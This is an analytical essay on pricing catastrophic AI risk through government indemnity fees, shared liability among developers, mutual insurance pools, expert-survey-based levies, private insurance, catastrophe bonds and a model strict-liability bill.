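The government also sells some nuclear operators indemnity, a promise to cover damages beyond their private insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees* lists the prices. The highest level of cover, between $400 million and $500 million, costs $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity in the plant's license, so a plant licensed for 3 million kilowatts would pay $90,000 a year. For less than $100 million of cover, the rate is $6 and the same plant would pay $18,000. For large reactors, the industry's second layer has largely replaced this indemnity.

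Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that such a fee cannot have encouraged operators to take more care, except by designing a smaller plant. Better training or an extra cooling pump would not have changed the bill. The fee is cruder than an output levy in one respect, because an operator running its plant at half power still pays for its full licensed capacity.

An AI indemnity fee based on the computing power used to train a model would have the same defect. It would encourage developers to train smaller models, which might well be safer, but developers who used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee whatever their safeguards. The next section examines Trout's alternative, which is to price government indemnity using experts' estimates of each developer's risk.

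### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Several writers want to adapt the nuclear scheme to AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme modeled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) contains the most developed proposal for sharing the largest losses. It starts from the problem that a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court might order. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and estimates put the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. A developer that would go bankrupt long before paying such sums has no financial reason to consider damages beyond what it could pay.

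Under Friedman's proposal, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first. If it ran out of money, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a failed rival.

Suppose five equal developers could each pay up to $100 billion, and each has a one-in-100 chance every year of causing a $300 billion catastrophe. Today the victims would receive $100 billion, the most the responsible developer could pay. Under shared liability they would receive all $300 billion, because the other four developers would cover the remaining $200 billion by paying $50 billion each. For a catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic, all five together could pay only about 3% of the cost.

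The effect on safety is less direct. Suppose one developer could halve its risk by spending $600 million a year. This would prevent an average of $1.5 billion of harm a year, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the developer can never lose more than $100 billion, so it would save only $500 million a year and would not buy the safeguard. Shared liability does not change the developer's calculation, but it gives each of its four rivals a reason to want the developer to be safer, because each would save $250 million a year. The five firms together now bear the full $1.5 billion.

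The scheme may also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has used up its own resources. In the example, the developer loses its whole $100 billion with or without the scheme, so it has no new reason to be careless.

Friedman sees a drawback to this threshold, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to someone less scrupulous. He therefore considers having rivals pay sooner. If they started paying once damages passed $50 billion, the safeguard would save the developer only $250 million a year, half as much as before. He suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan, which would restore some of the lost incentive if the developer survived and had enough income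 to repay it.

He adds that judgment-proof companies already create moral hazard, and the public is left to pay. Shifting the loss to rival developers would at least place it on companies that understand the technology and might be able to influence one another. This reply is persuasive as far as victims are concerned, but the effect on safety depends on what the rivals can actually do.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also depends on courts holding somebody liable. If a victim cannot prove which model caused the damage, there is no unpaid judgment for the other developers to share. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that insurance likewise will not make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless the law holds them liable for it.

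### A formula that rewards being small

Friedman would charge riskier developers a larger share of the unpaid damages, so each would have a reason to become safer even when another developer caused the catastrophe. He compares this to how the US government charges banks for deposit insurance, using a formula that combines financial and risk measures. For AI, he suggests approximating risk with inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values it learns in training), and revenue from AI products. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, he lists only computing power and AI revenue.

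The incentive could be very strong. If one of the five developers halved its score while the others' scores stayed the same, its share of a rival's unpaid damages would fall from a quarter to a seventh. It would save an average of about $860 million a year, more than the $500 million it would save by halving its own risk of causing a catastrophe.

But a developer would earn that saving by changing whatever the formula measured. If the formula measured revenue, a developer could lower its score by selling less, but not by adding a monitoring system. The charge would then work partly like an output levy, since two developers with the same sales and the same amount of computing would owe the same share however carefully they worked. Computing power and parameter counts are better guides to danger than sales, because larger models are often more capable, but they are poor indicators of a developer's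 safeguards. A formula that rewarded safeguards would have to include audits or test results, which have their own measurement problems.

### Would rivals police one another?

Shared liability gives developers a strong reason to share safety tools. If a developer invented a method that halves the risk of catastrophe and gave it to its four rivals, their reduced risk would save the inventor $250 million a year per rival, or $1 billion in total. Under an experience-rated levy that compares firms with each other, the inventor would lose money by making its rivals safer. Friedman expects shared liability to encourage companies to develop methods that none could easily profit from alone because others can copy them once they are public.

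Getting a careless rival to spend its own money is harder. In the earlier example, the developer would not buy a $600 million safeguard that saved it $500 million. A rival that stood to save $250 million could offer to pay the $100 million shortfall and still gain $150 million. If the safeguard cost $900 million, the shortfall would be $400 million, more than any one rival would gain. At least two rivals would have to contribute, and each would try to free-ride on the others unless they could make a binding agreement. A developer that expected such offers might also delay buying safeguards it would otherwise pay for itself.

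Rivals could threaten a careless developer instead of paying it, but they would first need to know what it was doing. AI companies guard their methods closely, and a competitor that asked to inspect a new model might have motives other than safety.

Nuclear operators solved part of this problem with a shared inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute inspects plants and spreads good practices. Operators must join it if they insure through the industry's mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

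The institute's success is good evidence that companies can police one another, but weak evidence that shared payments make them do so. Trout attributes it to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation, and public trust so fragile that one company's accident could hurt them all. The payments after an accident were only part of what operators had to fear. AI developers may not share a reputation to the same extent, since customers who lose confidence in one can often switch to another.

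Competitors can still cooperate. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals, even though they compete for clients and could buy ordinary insurance. They get cheaper or better cover, which is a more dependable reason to join than concern about a rival's conduct.

### Pools modeled on shipowners' clubs

Shipping has the longest experience with mutual insurance of this kind. In 1855, British shipowners who could not find insurance for injuries and damage to other people's property began to insure one another. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, reports that 12 such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. The clubs share claims above $10 million and buy more insurance together. Members must meet safety standards, and a club can charge careless owners more or refuse to cover their ships.

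Afroze proposes similar pools for AI agents in finance, health care and hiring. Companies that sell or use AI would have to join above a certain size, such as 10,000 AI hiring decisions a year. Contributions would depend on how many people a member's systems affect, with reductions for practices such as bias audits and human supervision. A victim would claim from the pool instead of suing, without having to prove fault. The pool would then recover its money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm.

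The recovery rule answers the main objection to replacing lawsuits, at least for careless members. But, as under negligence law, a member that follows all the rules pays nothing extra for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to look for precautions the rules do not mention.

Members of a mutually owned pool still have a reason to free-ride. In a pool of 1,000 equal members, each pays only a thousandth of any claim, including its own. Afroze is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that mutual ownership removes moral hazard because everyone pays when one member has a large loss. Shipowners' clubs control the problem by inspecting members, charging careless ones more and turning the worst away. An AI pool would need the same powers and would have to use them against its largest contributors.

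Small, frequent harms suit such a pool better than catastrophes, because its managers could see which members generated the most claims and raise their charges. For catastrophes, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) recommends an insurance requirement that excludes routine risks and encourages a specialized insurer or mutual. The requirement would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer insured by its own captive would still bear the risk itself, and no outsider with money at stake would check its safety.

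Another problem for any national pool is deciding who can claim from it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. An American fund could collect levies from developers but leave their victims abroad unable to claim. Tran also asks why taxpayers should cover private AI risks when AI products, unlike vaccines, do not clearly provide a public good.

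### Safety agreements and antitrust law

Any of these schemes would bring competitors together to discuss safety, which could conflict with antitrust law. Friedman thinks US courts would probably uphold genuine safety agreements, since they usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Afroze also wants limited antitrust immunity for pools, because their members would jointly decide contributions and safety standards.

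Such an exemption could be dangerous if it were too broad. Developers that share liability would have a reason to agree to sell less. In a compulsory pool, a board of established companies could suspend a new competitor's cover and force it out of business. An exemption could therefore allow developers to share test results, safety tools and incident reports, while leaving agreements on prices, sales and release dates illegal. A public regulator could decide whether to suspend a member, or suspended members could at least have a right to appeal.

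## Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

A developer's safety record is almost no help in estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, because nearly every developer will have a record without one. Strict liability does not depend on a record, since a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. However, this incentive is limited because a company can lose only what it owns.

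Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, calculates how much of the incentive this removes. Suppose a company worth $800 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million. Baker assumes that a bill of $400 billion would already bankrupt the company, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. Any damage beyond that makes no difference to the company, so its expected loss is $40 million, or 8% of the expected damage. If it could lose the full $800 billion, its share would be 16%.

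The company's safety spending falls short by less than this suggests. Baker's figures imply that every $20 million spent on safety cuts the risk to a tenth of what it was. The company would stop at $13.3 million, while the ideal for society is $35.2 million. It bears 8% of the harm but spends 38% of the ideal amount, because the first few million dollars do so much good. The expected harm that remains, however, is about $109 million instead of $8.7 million. (Baker's figure of $122 million appears to include the safety spending.)

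Even a company that could pay every judgment might not have to pay for much of the harm it caused. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown, and courts rarely make anyone pay for a recession. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes other harms for which nobody could sue or collect, including human extinction, a disaster that destroys the legal system, and one that kills a million people and creates more liability than any company or insurer could pay.

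### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024) proposes charging developers before any disaster happens. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of effective computing power (the number of operations, adjusted for more efficient training methods) would have to join a government program. An agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and about once a year it would survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. The two estimates would determine the scale of fees that developers pay for each training run. In return, the government would cover the damage if a disaster happened.

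In Baker's example, the fee would be $500 million. If the experts judged that a safeguard had halved the risk, the fee would fall by $250 million, so the developer would buy the safeguard if it cost less than that.

Basing the fee on an expert survey works only if the experts consider each developer's safeguards. Trout's sample question concerns a model trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends that the fee depend on computing power too. If the experts knew nothing else about a model, careful and careless developers using the same computing power would pay the same fee, the defect he criticizes in the old nuclear fees. He also mentions individualized fees, which he expects developers to lower by reducing the risks named in the survey. For individualized fees, the experts would need detailed access to each company.

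Charging per training run also has drawbacks. A developer that added a monitoring system after training would get nothing back, and it would owe no more for a model with a billion users than for one that hardly anyone used. An annual fee on every model in use would deal with both problems.

A complete indemnity would also remove the $40 million incentive the company already has. The government could instead leave the company liable for the first $400 billion and charge $460 million for the rest. Halving the risk would then save the company $230 million in fees and $20 million in expected liability, which together equal the $250 million of expected harm it prevents.

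### Rewarding honest estimates

Nobody can check an estimate of a one-in-10,000 risk against events, so the government cannot pay experts for being right. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more when their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. In simplified form, the score for an answer is

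$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of experts who give the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right).$$

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose the experts rate a risk as high or low. Those who think it is high expect 50% of the group to say "high", while those who think it is low expect 20%. An expert who thinks the risk is high therefore expects the average prediction to be about 35%, which is less than the 50% they expect to say "high".

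| Expert's honest view | Expected share answering "high" | Expected average prediction | Score for answering "high" | Score for answering "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 35% | +0.36 | −0.26 |
| Low | 20% | 26% | −0.26 | +0.08 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do better by telling the truth, as long as they believe most of the others will too. Trout says the available studies support the theory but that it needs more testing.

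If every expert sincerely underestimates a risk, the government will pay them all and set the fee too low. Nuclear power shows how large such errors can be. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers in the 1970s expected one serious incident in about 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one in 20,000 years. A fee based on the government's figure would have been 50 times lower than one based on the insurers' figure.

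### Developers' reasons to mislead

Developers want low fees, so they have a reason to report low risks. Suppose the government averages the answers of 100 respondents, who all put the risk at one in 10,000. A developer that says zero instead lowers its own $500 million fee by $5 million. To deter this, lying would have to cost the developer more than $5 million in lost survey payments. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee.

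Ignoring a developer's answer about its own risk removes the temptation to understate it, but the developer's answers still affect its rivals' fees, so it may be tempted to exaggerate their risks. If it claims that a rival's risk is one in 100, the average estimate roughly doubles and the rival owes about $495 million more. Trout sees this rivalry as a protection against developers agreeing to report low risks. That seems right, but exaggerating rivals' risks is also dishonest.

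To prevent collusion, Trout would impose heavy fines and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from surveying experts just before the government does, since people who have seen the others' answers no longer rely on their own opinions to predict those answers. But academics already publish surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic risk, and a government could hardly forbid these surveys.

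The main protection is that most respondents would be independent experts with no conflict of interest, but there may not be enough of them. In his 2025 article on insurance, Trout himself says that virtually all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry. The government might have to choose between independent experts who know little about a company's systems and well-informed ones who have worked for it or hope to.

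### When nobody knows the answer

Experts may also disagree by factors of thousands. Suppose 99 of them put the chance of a $5 trillion disaster at one in a million and one puts it at one in 100. The average is about one in 10,000, which gives a fee of $505 million. The median, or middle answer, is one in a million, which gives a fee of $5 million. Trout does not say how the government should combine the answers. With the average, a single extreme answer can change the fee greatly, whether it comes from an expert who is right or a developer who is lying. The median protects against the lying developer but also ignores the expert who is right.

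Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They prefer liability because a court sets damages after the harm, when the facts are clearer. This is a strong argument for disasters whose damages a company could pay, but nobody could sue after human extinction.

Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have been much worse. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of a system whose training and deployment created a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. The developer would pay a millionth of the value of preventing extinction, spread across lawsuits over related accidents. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the lives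 of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion.

A court would therefore have to estimate the same tiny probability that Weil and Arnold say a tax office cannot estimate, though the court would at least have a real accident to study. Trout objects that different courts would reach very different figures, that such damages might violate constitutional limits, and that companies might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. There may also be no smaller accident before a catastrophe.

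Trout's fee does not depend on a warning accident, but for extinction it is purely a corrective tax, since the government could not compensate anyone afterward. The amount would depend heavily on the agency's estimate of the risk and on whose lives it counted. For a one-in-a-million risk, the fee would be $80 billion if the agency counted everyone alive and about $3.4 billion if it counted only Americans. For a one-in-1,000 risk to the whole world, it would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. That would amount to a ban, so a government that believed the estimate might as well prohibit the training run.

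### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to match developers' contributions to safety research. Under his formula, called quadratic financing, a project that receives contributions $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n$ ends up with

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\cdots+\sqrt{c_n}\right)^2.$$

If five developers each give $1 million, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million and nobody else contributes, the government adds nothing. The formula directs government money toward research that helps several companies, which each company would otherwise leave the others to fund.

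It also rewards a developer that disguises one contribution as several. A developer that routed its $5 million through five apparently separate contributors would collect the $20 million too. Trout acknowledges the need for safeguards against this. Checking for disguised contributions should be easier than in a program open to the public, because there are only a few leading developers.

### How bank premiums came to depend on risk

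The United States has already changed one government insurance charge from a flat rate to a risk-based one. For almost 60 years, commercial banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) paid the same rate on each dollar of deposits, no matter how risky their lending was. After many banks failed in the 1980s, Congress required premiums based on risk in 1991.

In 1993 the FDIC began to set banks' deposit insurance premiums by the capital they held against losses and the ratings government examiners gave them. The safest banks paid 23 cents a year per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. A bank with $1 billion of deposits could save at most $800,000 a year by moving to a safer group.

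Congress then weakened the incentive by treating the premium mainly as a way to fill the insurance fund. Under a 1996 law, the FDIC could not charge the best-rated banks while the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. For most of the next decade, more than 90% of banks paid nothing. These banks had no premium to reduce by becoming safer, and they could take in new deposits without paying for the extra risk. A later reform let the FDIC charge every bank again from 2007.

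An AI risk charge could fail in the same way if lawmakers suspended it whenever the fund looked full. The FDIC also had advantages that an AI agency would lack. Its examiners were already inspecting banks, and thousands of past failures gave it evidence about which banks were likely to fail.

### What insurers would charge

Private insurers could also price a developer's risk, and they would lose their own money if they priced it too low. But few want to cover AI catastrophes. Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of private cover for damage and liability. That is 0.4% of the $5 trillion in Baker's example.

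His 2025 article asks when insurance makes companies safer despite moral hazard. He finds it most promising for rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors do little to discourage them. The studies he cites found that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but did little to reduce frequent minor pollution and sometimes increased it. An insurer is also more careful when a few policyholders could each cost it a very large sum, because inspecting them is worth the expense.

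He recommends requiring only the leading developers to carry insurance, of $2 billion or more each. Insurers told him that catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the insured amount, and he expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If developers did not set up a mutual to provide the rest, the government could force insurers to provide it through a joint company.

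At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and a 20% discount for safety would be worth at most $6 million a year. Insurers can have more influence by refusing to cover a developer until it adopts a particular safeguard. Many cyber insurers already require customers to use more than a password to log in. An insurer can set this kind of condition without knowing exactly how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

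If insurers cannot tell safe developers from dangerous ones, they will base premiums on things like company size and the industries that use the AI. Trout concedes that such premiums would mainly limit deployment and would do less to make developers careful. An output levy has the same limitation.

Trout and colleagues think billions of dollars in AI insurance coverage is possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. For the worst disasters, they want the government to pay for losses beyond what private companies can bear. In return, the government could demand security measures or premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce.

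The federal terrorism insurance program shows why the government should charge for such protection. After an attack, insurers pay the first part of the claims and the government shares the extreme losses, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard.

### Selling the risk to investors

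A catastrophe bond transfers the risk to investors. They put money into a separate account, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that AI bonds would lose 2% of their value a year on average. Investors would want another four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the covered amount each year. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only 0.01% of $5 trillion, although AI Frontiers thinks the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

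The price of a bond could still reward safety on the small part of the risk that the bond covers. Suppose a developer pays 10% a year for $100 million of cover, which is five times the expected payout, and then halves its risk. If investors still charged five times the expected payout, the price would fall to 5%. The developer would save $5 million a year, although the expected payout would fall by only $1 million.

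For this to happen, investors have to notice the improvement. AI Frontiers proposes a surcharge tied to an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Developers could try to game such an index, as they could test scores. Those who distrusted the index could demand a higher return on their investment, but Trout and colleagues doubt that investors would know enough about AI companies to judge. Catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

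The choice of trigger also affects the incentive. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but the payout might not match the actual damage. Investors could also pay when the whole industry's losses exceed a threshold. Nobody would have to trace the harm to one company, but developers would share the cost of one another's failures, as they do under a pooled levy.

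### Why the price needs liability behind it

A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible. If courts made a developer pay for just a tenth of the harm it caused, preventing $100 million of harm would save the insurer only $10 million. The insurer would therefore offer a correspondingly small discount, even if the law required developers to buy insurance.

A bond that pays out after a measurable event is a partial exception, since its payout does not depend on a court. But a developer that expected no liability would have little reason to buy one unless the law required it.

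The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, wrote for state legislatures to adopt. It would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. These include at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

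Developers could not avoid paying by arguing that the AI had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to customers. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A developer that published an open-weight model would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes during the next five years, including those caused by modified versions.

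The bill would settle whether strict liability applies to the AI harms it covers, which courts might otherwise take years to decide. Strict liability already applies to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* notes that courts have traditionally identified these by their risk of physical harm. A cyberattack that steals data or money may not qualify. The bill would cover an attack that disrupted a power grid, but it might not cover a theft that caused no disruption.

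The bill does not require developers to carry insurance or hold enough assets to pay. Under the bill, the company in Baker's example would face an expected loss of $40 million, but the other $460 million would still fall on the public unless the government charged for it in advance.
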